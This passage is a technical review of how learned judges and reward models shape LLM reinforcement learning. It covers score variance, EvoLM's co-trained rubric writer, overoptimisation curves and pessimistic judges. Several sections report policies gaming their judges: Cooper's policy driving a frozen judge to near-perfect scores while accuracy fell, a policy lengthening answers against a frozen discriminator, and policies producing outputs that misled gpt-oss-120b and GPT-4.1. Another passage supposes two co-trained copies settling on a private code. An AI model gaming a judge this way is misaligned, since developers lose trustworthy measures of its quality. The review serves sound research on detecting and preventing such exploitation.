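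The variance of the judge's scores equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two randomly chosen answers. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap. A judge that scores three answers 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500 in the correct order is perfectly accurate, but training on those scores does very little to make the policy favor the first answer.

The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a proven lower bound proportional to variance^(−1/3). If the variance falls to an eighth, the bound doubles. This holds for both the judge's score and true quality. When the variance is small, the gradient is small too, and it cannot grow quickly because the higher derivatives are also small.

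A second theorem compares a perfectly accurate judge with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The accurate judge can be arbitrarily slower at improving true quality if it gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate judge can still improve true quality quickly if it scores one very good answer far above the rest, because the policy moves towards that answer and the order of the others hardly matters. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

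These theorems concern plain policy gradient methods, which don't rescale the scores. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would solve the problem if the small gaps between scores were reliable, but it also magnifies the judge's errors. Under GRPO, a judge whose scores vary little is therefore likely to produce erratic updates, or no updates if its scores are identical.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues put all the scores on a common scale and trained the policy with each judge in the first table. They used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average of the others but does not divide by the spread. The gold judge with compressed scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate judges with higher variance. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the trained judges raised the gold score more than training with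 the gold judge did. With longer training, the gold score under the trained judges levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

Across the judges, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold score after one pass. The average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94, while accuracy alone correlated negatively. That negative correlation comes largely from the compressed judge, which the researchers built to be accurate and nearly flat, and they warn that it wouldn't hold for every set of judges. Among the five ordinary judges, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so we can't tell from those five which one was responsible for the gain.

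A second experiment shows why variance is not enough. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with each of four public reward models. The reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the gold score did not rise to match.

The best judge also depended on the policy, since a judge can separate one policy's answers clearly but give another's nearly equal scores. Even a judge that makes no errors may therefore need retraining, because after a long policy phase every answer may satisfy its old criteria, and it would need new ones to tell the answers apart.

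### Credit for single steps

A single score for a whole solution treats all its steps alike. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, training also makes the six correct steps before it less likely. Over many samples this roughly cancels out, because the same correct steps also appear in successful solutions. With a judge that can identify step seven as the mistake, the policy needs fewer samples to learn the same thing. *RL Tango* and *ARCO* both use step scores for this purpose.

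A judge can also explain what went wrong. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, tested whether better explanations help. Their policy writes a solution, and a verifier accepts or rejects it and comments on it. The policy then revises any rejected solution, for up to 20 rounds. To isolate the effect of the comments, they replaced the verifier's verdicts with the correct ones.

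On hard maths problems, comments from the untrained model Qwen3-8B raised accuracy by 5.2 points compared with a stock message saying that the solution appeared to be incorrect. Comments from a trained verifier added another 3.2 points. No weights changed during this test, so it shows that better comments help a policy repair an answer, but not that the policy would learn more from them in training.

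### Shared weights

Practice at grading might make a model better at answering. *EvoLM* provides one test of this by comparing a single Qwen3-8B trained in both roles with two separate copies. Both policies averaged 69.3% over twelve benchmarks, so there was no sign that sharing improved the policy overall, though it halved the memory needed. The shared model scored 86.2% on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, against 79.5% for the separate policy, which did better on several reasoning tests. The team evaluated the separate policy slightly earlier in training than the shared one.

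In the other direction, Wu and Raghunathan found that training a policy on an answer key made it only slightly better at checking its own solutions.

### How *EvoLM* trains its rubric writer

*EvoLM* (University of Washington, Allen Institute for AI and University of Pennsylvania) is one of the most detailed tests of whether a judge should keep learning. One Qwen3-8B model writes both the answers and the rubrics. A much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, applies the rubrics and stays frozen throughout. The questions cover general chat, maths, code and instruction following, and the training loop uses no answer keys or human labels.

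In the policy phase, the frozen rubric writer produces one rubric for each question. The policy writes eight answers, the scorer gives each a mark between 0 and 1, and GRPO turns the marks into an update. After 50 updates, the roles switch. The rubric writer now produces several rubrics for a question, and the scorer applies each of them to two answers, one of which is presumed better. The reward for a rubric is

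reward = 0.7 × (score of the preferred answer − score of the other) + 0.3 × format

The format term is 1 if the rubric follows a fixed template and 0 if it doesn't. If one valid rubric gives the preferred answer 0.9 and the other answer 0.5, while a second valid rubric gives both 0.8, the first rubric receives a reward of 0.58 and the second 0.30. Training therefore favours rubrics that score the two answers further apart.

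To get the pairs without labels, the system matches an answer from the current policy with one the policy generated for the same question 20 to 100 steps earlier, and treats the newer one as better. The paper calls this temporal contrast. Nobody checks that the newer answer is better, so if the policy has got worse, the rubric writer is rewarded for preferring the worse answer.

The paper derives the rubric reward from a statistical model in which the rubric is a hidden explanation for why one answer beats another. The ideal rubric writer maximises the average log-probability that the preferred answer wins under the Bradley-Terry formula, minus a KL penalty. In practice, the team replaced the log-probability with the plain difference in scores and added the format term.

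Training made the rubrics more specific. The average criterion grew from 59 characters early in training to 112 at the end, while the number of criteria stayed at three or four. Bare labels such as "Keyword Frequency" fell from 21.9% of criteria in the untrained model to 0.3% after training. The share of criteria that contained an expected value, like the 144 in the rectangle question, rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. A small scorer can check for such a value without solving the problem, but the rubric writer has to solve it correctly first.

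The team compared this loop with several fixed judges. In two comparisons, they first trained the rubric writer with the policy frozen, then froze the rubric writer and trained the policy. The table also gives each judge's score on RewardBench 2, a fixed benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers the right answer.

| Judge during policy training | Retrained? | RewardBench 2 | Policy average |
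|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-RM-V2, a reward model that outputs one number | No | 86.4% | 59.7% |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | No | 36.6% | 66.7% |
| Rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | No | 26.2% | 67.5% |
| Rubric writer trained first, on inferred-question pairs | No | 47.2% | 68.0% |
| Rubric writer trained first, on rubric-conditioned pairs | No | 46.0% | 68.3% |
| Rubric writer and policy in alternation | Yes | 46.0% | 69.3% |

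### How much of the gain comes from alternating?

The alternating loop beat the two sequential versions by 1.3 and 1.0 points. *EvoLM* credits this to rubrics that adapt as the policy changes. But the sequential versions also learned from different pairs, because a frozen policy has no newer and older answers to use for temporal contrast.

They used two substitutes, inferred-question pairs and rubric-conditioned pairs. To make an inferred-question pair, the policy reads one of its answers, guesses what the question was, and answers the guessed question. The original answer counts as better than the new one. In a rubric-conditioned pair, an answer the policy wrote with the rubric in view counts as better than one it wrote without seeing the rubric.

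The ablations allow a fairer comparison because they include alternating loops with these same substitutes. Alternation reached 68.6% with both kinds of pairs, while sequential training reached 68.0% with inferred-question pairs and 68.3% with rubric-conditioned pairs. The advantage of alternation therefore shrinks to 0.6 and 0.3 points when both methods use the same source of pairs.

The paper is also inconsistent about which pairs produced the headline figure. Its description of the method gives a mixture of all three sources as the default, but according to the ablations and an appendix, the main run used temporal contrast alone. The difference matters because the loop that mixed all three reached only 67.8%, below both sequential versions.

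The one-point gap between the alternating loop and the better sequential version could be chance. *EvoLM* reports no repeated runs or error bars. Two benchmarks account for the whole gap. The alternating loop scored 6.0 points higher on HumanEval+ and 7.1 higher on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, but slightly lower on the other ten taken together. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so a 6-point gap has a sampling error of about 4 points, before any allowance for variation between training runs.

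The frequency ablation has the same problem. The policy averaged 67.9% with 2 updates per phase, 68.5% with 10, 68.6% with 20, 69.3% with 50 and 68.7% with 100. The paper's explanation is that very short phases leave neither side time to learn, while long ones let the judge and policy become mismatched. That is plausible, but the results for 10, 20 and 100 differ by only 0.2 points, and the only evidence that 50 is best is a single run.

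The same run also scores best in the comparisons of pair source and of time gap between answers. If its score was high by chance, it would win all three comparisons. Ten other alternating runs, each varying one of these three settings, average 68.5%, which is much closer to the 68.0% and 68.3% from sequential training.

One ablation is hard to reconcile with the idea that better rubrics drove the improvement. It removed the format term and rewarded each rubric only for putting the pair in the right order. By the end of training, only 23% of the rubrics followed the template, but the policy averaged 69.5%, the highest figure in the paper. Perhaps the scorer could still interpret the malformed rubrics. Even so, the paper's claim that the format term was essential is hard to accept.

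*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, a conference abstract describing the same approach, also uses the simpler right-or-wrong reward. It reports 69.5% for alternation and 68.4% to 68.7% for sequential training, again a gap of about a point. But it reports 70.0% for a loop whose scorer has only 0.6 billion weights, compared with 67.9% in *EvoLM*. A change in the rubric reward, perhaps combined with chance, shifted that result by 2.1 points, about twice the claimed benefit of alternating.

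The team also tried other base models. With OLMo-3-7B, the alternating loop scored 64.0% and a loop with a frozen, untrained rubric writer scored 63.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 43.8% and 42.2%, but the frozen version collapsed to 0.2% on AlpacaEval, and excluding that benchmark narrows the gap to about 0.3 points.

These results are consistent with alternation helping by a few tenths of a point or not at all. They give clearer evidence that rubrics work better than the Skywork model. The paper gives no score for the policy before training, so we can't tell how much any of the methods improved it.

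### Why the best judges on benchmarks did not train the best policies

Skywork-RM-V2 scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2 but produced the worst policy by 7 points. *EvoLM* attributes this to overoptimisation and argues that fixed criteria cannot adapt to a policy that is learning. But four other frozen judges, all rubric writers and one of them untrained, produced policies between 66.7% and 68.3%, so being frozen was not enough to cause Skywork's poor result.

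Overoptimisation remains possible, but the paper reports only how the policies did at the end of training, which is not enough to confirm it.

The results of Razin and colleagues suggest two further explanations. A benchmark contains answers from other models, and a judge can grade those well but the policy's poorly. A benchmark also measures how often the judge ranks answers correctly, but not how far apart it scores them. Their judge with compressed scores would top any accuracy benchmark built on the same preferences, yet the policy learned slowly from it. Either problem could have affected Skywork, but *EvoLM* does not measure Skywork's accuracy or the variance of its scores on the policy's answers.

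The same mismatch appears when the scorer gets larger:

| Scorer | RewardBench 2 | Policy average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 22.1% | 67.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| 4 billion | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| 14 billion | 67.6% | 69.0% |
| 32 billion | 66.5% | 67.7% |

A threefold improvement on RewardBench 2 brought no consistent improvement in the policy. *EvoLM* suggests that a larger scorer can cope with vague criteria, so the rubric writer is under less pressure to be precise. The 14-billion-weight scorer doesn't fit this account, because it trained a policy almost as good as the best. Much of the variation comes from programming. The policy trained with the 4-billion-weight scorer trails the one trained with the 1.7-billion-weight scorer by 2.8 points, and two coding benchmarks account for about 2 of those points. The table shows that RewardBench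 2 is a poor guide to the policy in this system, but it can't show that smaller scorers are better, because it has only one run per scorer.

Accuracy still matters. RM-Gemma-2B had high variance but failed to improve true quality because it was often wrong. A more useful test of a judge would measure both its accuracy and its variance on recent answers from the policy it is about to train. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the two together predicted improvement better than either alone.

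### The case for a fixed judge

If most of the benefit comes from having a suitable judge, it may be enough to train one well and then freeze it. *EvoLM* offers some evidence for this. It froze the rubric writer from its main run and used it to train Llama-3.1-8B from scratch. Llama reached 46.9%, compared with 43.8% when it wrote its own rubrics and trained in alternation. The frozen rubric writer came from a stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, but it does suggest that the quality of the rubrics can matter more than whether they keep changing.

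Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, keep the judge frozen by design. They train language models on pairs of chemical tasks that reverse each other, such as describing a molecule and reconstructing it from the description. Two copies of the same model start with the same weights. One is the policy and writes a description. The other is frozen, and the policy's reward depends on how probable the original molecule is, according to the frozen copy, given that description:

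reward = average log-probability of the original's symbols + α × format

If the policy describes propan-1-ol only as an alcohol with three carbon atoms, the description also fits propan-2-ol. The frozen copy has to divide its probability between the two molecules, so the reward is low. Saying where the oxygen is attached raises the reward. The original molecule is the reference, so nobody has to write a reference description. The format term is 1 for a valid output and 0 otherwise, and α is large enough that an invalid output should never score higher than a valid one.

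Kong and colleagues froze the judge to save computation and to keep the reward stable. Freezing also limits how far the two copies can drift together, because the frozen copy can only reward descriptions it can already interpret. If both were trained to make the reconstruction succeed, they could in principle settle on a private code that is meaningless to a chemist.

With ChemDFM, an existing chemistry model, the method raised the overlap between the policy's descriptions and expert ones from 0.286 to 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of chemical reactions whose products the model predicted exactly rose from 55.9% to 60.1%. These scores matter more than the improvement in reconstruction, because the policy was trained to maximise something close to reconstruction. The gains were sometimes small when labelled examples were already available. For example, when the model was asked which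 ingredients would make a given product, its share of exact answers rose only from 31.1% to 32.3%.

In a second version of the method, the copies swap tasks after each phase. The new judge is a frozen copy of the latest policy, so it improves between phases even though nobody trains it to judge. Performance in both directions kept rising over four rounds with real data, and rose less steadily when the model generated part of the data. Kong and colleagues left training the judge alongside the policy for future work, so their results show that a frozen judge can work, but not that it works better than one trained alongside the policy.

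Wu and Raghunathan put more effort into training the judge before freezing it. Their verifier needs to find the flaw in a plausible wrong solution, but an answer key only shows that the final answer is wrong. A model can often find the flaw when it has a correct solution for comparison. So they run the same model with and without the correct solution, and train it to give the same verdicts and comments without the solution as it gives with it. They also reward the verifier for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

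The policy then learns to revise its solutions in response to comments from the frozen verifier. The policy's reward still comes from the answer key and the verifier only gives feedback, so the policy gains nothing by getting the verifier to accept a wrong solution. This removes much of the danger of freezing the verifier, but the method needs questions with known answers.

Wu and Raghunathan started from a policy that had stopped improving under ordinary training on the answer key. After training with the verifier, the policy did better even on first attempts, before receiving any comments. Accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on problems that the original Qwen3-8B had never solved in 32 tries, and from 36.7% to 47.7% on problems it had solved less than a fifth of the time. The same number of extra updates without the verifier did not improve accuracy.

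Most of that gain did not depend on a better verifier. In another experiment, the policy commented on its own solutions during training, with no trained verifier. Over both sets of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% when the trained verifier supplied the comments. The verifier made more difference when the policy could revise. After 20 rounds of revision, accuracy was 43.3% with the verifier and 39.4% without it. Wu and Raghunathan ran only one round of this training. They suggest retraining the verifier on the improved policy's harder mistakes, but did not test this.

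## How does the policy exploit a frozen judge?

We can write any score as the sum of two parts:

score = true quality + error

The policy's update depends only on the judge's score, which is the sum of the answer's quality and the judge's error. If a policy writes 100 answers and the update favours the one with the highest score, that answer is probably better than most of the others, but the judge probably also overrated it. Training makes whatever earns reward more common, including answers that the judge overrates, so a policy can exploit a judge without any plan to deceive it.

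### How much of a high score is real

Suppose that quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that neither depends on the other. Measure quality from the policy's average, in units that give it a variance of 1, and let the errors average zero with variance s². An answer with score t and quality x must have an error of t − x, so the probability density of that combination is proportional to

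exp(−x²/2) × exp(−(t − x)²/(2s²))

As a function of x, this is another bell curve, centred where x²/2 + (t − x)²/(2s²) is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives x = (t − x)/s², and therefore

expected quality = t / (1 + s²)

On average, then, a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of a high score is real, where s² is the error variance. That fraction is 80% if s² is 0.25, 50% if it is 1, and 20% if it is 4.

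With an error variance of 1, the highest score among 100 answers averages about 3.5, and the quality of that answer averages about 1.8. Among 10,000 answers, the figures are about 5.4 and 2.7. The score overstates the gain by a factor of two, but quality still rises whenever the score does, so normally distributed errors waste effort without making the policy worse.

The real share also shrinks as answers become more alike. If training halves the standard deviation of quality, the variance of quality falls from 1 to 0.25. The judge is as accurate as before, so its error variance is still 1, and the real share drops from 50% to 20%.

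A bell curve makes huge errors almost impossible, but a learned judge may occasionally give a strange answer a very high score. Its errors then have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. If the errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, expected quality rises with the score at first and then falls back towards the average, to about 0.4 at a score of 10, 0.2 at 20 and 0.1 at 40. A true quality of 40 is so improbable that a score of 40 almost always comes from an ordinary answer with an enormous error.

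Heavy-tailed errors in the judge's scores alone would bring the policy back to roughly its starting quality. It would end up worse only if the errors also favoured bad answers, for example because a solution filled with assurances has less room for mathematics.

Reinforcement learning also compounds the problem, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 contains a trick that raises its score, while the other 15 tie. Under GRPO, that answer gets an advantage of 3.87 and the others get −0.26 each. These values don't depend on how much the judge overscores the trick, so GRPO limits the effect of any single mistake. But the next batch will contain the trick slightly more often, and later updates can build on it.

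### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) is the classic measurement of this process. Human labels would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion weights, the gold judge, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then trained policies against the small judges, in most runs without a KL penalty, and tracked both scores. The small judge's score kept rising, while the gold judge's score rose to a peak and then fell.

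For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here R is the change in gold score since the start of training, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one. The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly it erodes. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

| d | KL divergence | Change in true quality |
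|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 5.5 | 30 | 0.81 |
| 7.39 | 55 | 0 |
| 9 | 81 | −0.89 |

The derivative is a − b − b log d, so the gain peaks where log d = a/b − 1, which is 1 with these values. It falls back to zero where log d = a/b, which is 2. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than before training, although its score from the small judge may be the highest yet.

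Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed errors cannot produce such a curve. They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may reward length itself, and the policy can then lengthen its answers well past the point where length helps.

Larger judges had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, though judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the policy made little difference to when the gold score peaked, which happened at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion weights. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It limited how far the policy's KL divergence rose, but did not improve the gold score at a given KL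 divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

A policy can overoptimise even without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality.

### What the curve implies for the length of a policy phase

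A policy phase should end before the actual quality of the policy's answers peaks. A developer can't find that peak from the judge's score, which keeps rising afterward, so they need labels on the current policy's answers from a source other than the judge.

Without a KL penalty, KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. With the invented values above, a phase half the ideal length achieves 85% of the possible gain, and one twice the ideal length only 61%. Stopping early is therefore safer when the peak is uncertain.

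Gao and colleagues also worked out what the formula implies for a loop. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k equal phases, with a fresh judge for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final change in quality is

d(a − b log d + b log k)

Retraining therefore adds b × d × log k. With the invented values and a total distance of 7.39, one long phase gains nothing, two phases gain 2.56 and four gain 5.12. Retraining does not change the term containing a, so the policy still loses the part of each score that is ordinary noise.

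This prediction follows from the formula, but Gao and colleagues did not test it with repeated rounds. It cannot hold for very short phases, because otherwise splitting the same distance into more and more phases would give unlimited gains. It also assumes that each new judge is as good on the new answers as the first judge was on the old ones, which requires fresh labels.

A developer might hope to support one long phase by collecting far more labels in advance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, suggest that this is an expensive way to do it. In their model, a policy trained on M comparisons, with a KL divergence of at most K, can improve by no more than roughly

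σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given question. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving further from the initial policy cannot raise the bound. If p is 0.01, paying for 100 times as many comparisons, a million instead of 10,000, doubles the useful KL divergence from 4.6 to 9.2 but raises the largest possible gain by only 41%.

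To test this, the researchers used a gold judge with 70 billion weights and trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used each trained judge to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest judge, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and the square root of M explained only 80.3%. The data therefore support very slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.

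No policy was trained against these judges, and picking the best of 8,192 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 8. The theory also assumes that answers are chosen for comparison regardless of their quality. An alternating loop violates this assumption, because each judge phase collects labels on answers that the policy has learned to favour. The bound therefore applies to a single phase with a fixed set of labels, and a loop that keeps adding labels may get further. Aouad and colleagues leave that case for future work.

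### A frozen judge with the answer key in front of it

A judge might be hard to exploit if it can read the right answer. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested such a judge, a model with 1.5 billion weights that reads the question, a reference answer and the policy's solution, then outputs a score between 0 and 1. It was trained on 58,700 solutions for which a rule-based program and a language model agreed about correctness. On VerifyBench, a benchmark for this kind of judge, it was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% for a competitor with 9 billion weights.

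Hong and colleagues used GRPO to train two small policies on 10,000 maths problems, with three different rewards. The first came from Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the key. The second came from the judge, frozen throughout. The third, the Cooper method, came from the same judge, updated at every training step.

When the Qwen policy was trained against the frozen judge, the average score jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, as if almost every solution were correct. Over the same period, the policy's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58% to below 52%. With the updated judge, the average score stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%.

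| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, five-benchmark average | Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | Llama-3.2-1B, five-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6% | 54.6% | 29.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 57.6% | 57.5% | 34.2% | 42.2% |
| Frozen judge | 29.7% | 29.2% | 20.7% | 24.8% |
| Updated judge | 58.1% | 58.0% | 34.9% | 42.7% |

The paper reports an average of 38.9% for Qwen with the frozen judge, but the five benchmark scores it lists average 29.2%. By either figure, the policy ended far below its starting point. Judging errors unrelated to solution quality would not cause that drop, so the judge must have been rewarding features that displaced correct mathematics. Once nearly every solution scores close to 1.0, a correct solution has little advantage over an exploit, which makes recovery harder.

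Hong and colleagues could recognise reward hacking because they tracked both score and accuracy during training, which *EvoLM* did not report for its frozen Skywork model.

The judges' VerifyBench scores did not predict the collapse. The frozen judge scored 89.4% and the updated judge stayed at about 89.7% throughout training, but the policies trained with them were 29 points apart.

### What keeps Cooper's judge honest

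Cooper updates the judge using labels from a program called Math-Verify. In a check on 1,098 solutions, the program accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. But 549 of the 1,098 were correct, so it recognised only 63% of the correct solutions. It tends to reject correct solutions whose answers are in an unexpected format.

Math-Verify's acceptance is good evidence that a solution is right, but its rejections are unreliable, since 204 of the 738 solutions it rejected (28%) were right. A judge trained on those rejections would learn to mark down correct solutions with unusual formatting. Cooper instead takes one accepted solution from the policy and has a language model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer. After confirming that Math-Verify rejects the rewritten version, Cooper trains the judge to score the original above it.

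The average score was only slightly higher than with Math-Verify alone, by 0.54 points for Qwen (from 57.48% to 58.02%) and 0.50 for Llama. On MATH500, Qwen's improvement was two or three problems out of 500. So the experiment gives strong evidence that updating the judge prevented a collapse, but little evidence that a learned judge is worth having when a program can check the answers.

It is also unclear why the updates worked. Cooper makes its negative examples by rewriting correct answers, so they never include the policy's own exploits. If all 16 solutions to a question are exploits that Math-Verify rejects, Cooper has no correct answer to rewrite and skips the question, even though this is when the judge most needs correcting.

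The rewriting may still help indirectly. If a correct solution contains a misleading phrase, the incorrect rewrite may keep it, so the judge learns that the phrase doesn't distinguish right from wrong. Continued training on these pairs may instead keep the judge's scores dependent on the final answer. Or updating the judge at all may make its errors harder to exploit, because they shift with each update. To separate these explanations, one could compare Cooper with a version whose negatives are the policy's own wrong answers, and with another whose pairs come from an unrelated model.

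### A frozen discriminator

In adversarial training, the policy's exploits become negative examples for the judge. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2025) used this method to train small open models to imitate GPT-5-Chat. The training relied only on GPT-5-Chat's text, because OpenAI does not release the model's internal probabilities. The judge, a discriminator, learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answer higher than the policy's answer to the same question, while the policy learns to raise its own score.

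For comparison, they also trained a policy against a frozen discriminator. The policy first learned to imitate GPT-5-Chat's answers for one pass through the data. They then trained the discriminator on this policy's answers for two passes, froze it, and trained the policy against it. After about 300 updates, the policy was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), while GPT-5-Chat's answers averaged 329 on the main test set. The jointly trained policy showed no comparable jump in length.

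This resembles the length example from Gao and colleagues. A discriminator trained mostly on answers of a few hundred tokens has little basis for scoring one of 1,300, and if it has learned to reward detail, it may keep rewarding more detail without limit. With joint training, the discriminator's data would soon include the long answers, labeled as the policy's, and their scores would fall. A follow-up, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), supports part of this account by showing that the discriminator's reward depends on which of the policy's answers serve as negatives.

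Making the discriminator larger did not help. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter discriminator led to a score of 47.8 on the main test, compared with 48.9 for a 3-billion-parameter one.

The evidence for joint training has some weaknesses. Chi and colleagues describe it as stable for "thousands of training steps", but their schedule gives about 1,600 updates after the warm-up. Their comparison with the frozen discriminator tracks only length, so it would miss an exploit that didn't change length. They also chose the checkpoint to evaluate by taking the one GPT-4o scored highest among those with answers of acceptable length. Even with this length filter, the jointly trained policies wrote answers 13% to 33% longer than GPT-5-Chat's on the main test set. Joint training seems to have slowed the drift towards longer answers without stopping it. In nearly all the comparisons,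 human raters preferred the resulting models more than half the time, so the improvement was not just an artefact of GPT-4o's scoring.

### When the gold judge is misled as well

These experiments all need a measure of true quality, which often comes from a larger judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a policy can mislead the larger judge too. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as this larger "gold" judge. They trained smaller judges on its scores, froze them, and trained policies against them on general instructions.

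Every policy trained against a small judge that gave a score immediately ended up with a near-perfect score from that judge and a falling score from the gold judge. Increasing the small judge's size from 1.7 to 14 billion weights delayed the fall in the gold judge's score and raised its peak, but neither the larger size nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

Other judges learned from the gold judge's own reasoning to reason at length before giving a score. Policies trained against these judges earned steadily rising gold scores, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that one policy had learned to produce outputs that misled the gold judge. Similar outputs also misled GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which is the judge on a public benchmark where an 8-billion-parameter policy ranked among much stronger systems. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the pattern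 did not stop it.

As with Cooper, agreement on a fixed test set would not have predicted these outcomes. One judge that gave immediate scores used rubrics written by the gold judge and reached an agreement of 89.7 with it, on a scale where 100 is perfect, yet training against this judge led to a visible collapse in the gold score. The best reasoning judge reached 89.3, and training against it led to outputs that the gold judge rated highly.

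With these reasoning judges, the policies' gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates and then climbed quickly, so a test that stopped after a few hundred updates would have missed the change. The gold scores would have looked like success throughout, so only reading the answers could reveal the problem.

The finding weakens any result that relies only on a model's verdict, including the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' curve, though the policies in that study were much weaker. It also limits what retraining the judge can achieve. Liu and colleagues kept their judges frozen during policy training, but if a loop took its new labels from the same gold judge, that judge would label the misleading outputs as good. Retraining on those labels would strengthen the exploit instead of removing it.

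### Pessimistic judges

If retraining is expensive or the labels are unreliable, developers can instead improve the judge before freezing it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which of a judge's known flaws a policy will discover, so that developers can screen judges before training starts. Other teams train the judge on answers designed to fool it. A pessimistic judge gives low scores to answers that its data can't show to be good.

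Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, call their method PET. It starts with an ordinary judge trained on human comparisons. A fixed policy writes 64 answers to each prompt, and the judge selects the one it scores highest. The judge's weights then change to reduce the following loss:

loss = (score of the selected answer − score of a reference answer) + β × prediction error on the human comparisons

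The first part lowers the scores of the answers the judge currently rates highest, and the second keeps those scores consistent with the comparisons. An answer that deserves its high score should therefore keep it if the comparisons contain enough evidence, while the score of an answer rated highly by mistake falls because it lacks that support. The selection and the update repeat many times, forming a small adversarial loop, but the process never changes the policy's weights and requires no new labels. The researchers then froze the judge and trained a policy against it.

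The test task was summarising online posts, and the models had 1 billion weights. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct compared each policy's summaries with human ones, and the table gives the share of comparisons each policy won. Before reinforcement learning, the policy won 25.6%.

| Judge | Policy trained with a KL penalty | Policy trained without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

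Without a KL penalty, training collapsed with the ordinary judge but not with the pessimistic one. The policy trained with the pessimistic judge did well even though it moved far from its reference model, to a KL divergence of 114, so distance alone is a poor sign of exploitation.

But an ordinary judge with a KL penalty did almost as well, and the 0.6-point difference is too small to mean much. When Xu and colleagues varied the number of answers in their selection step, the win rate ranged from 36.6% to 39.2% with no clear pattern. The pessimistic method did better on a second task, writing film reviews with positive sentiment, where it scored 98.3% against 91.8% for the ordinary judge with a penalty. The model that scored sentiment had also produced the training labels, so it counts as the true reward for that task. For summaries, the evaluator is another language model, which a policy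 could mislead.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, apply the same idea without training a separate judge. In theory, their method finds the policy that scores highest under its worst-case judge, the one that fits the human comparisons while giving that policy as low a score as possible. They prove that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to minimising the sum of two simpler losses, a combination they call RPO. The first, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The second trains it to imitate good answers, such as the preferred ones.

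The paper's example has three possible answers, with true qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which the first answer beats the second. The initial policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, for an average quality of 0.675. Because the third answer isn't in the comparison, DPO can reach its minimum loss by giving the second answer zero probability and splitting the probability equally between the first and third. Average quality then falls to 0.5. The imitation loss prevents this by moving all the probability to the first answer.

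In tests by Xu and colleagues, RPO won 34.0% of summary comparisons, compared with 38.8% for plain DPO. But they are a competing team, and they tested much smaller models. RPO did better than DPO in the original experiments, which used 7-billion-parameter models.

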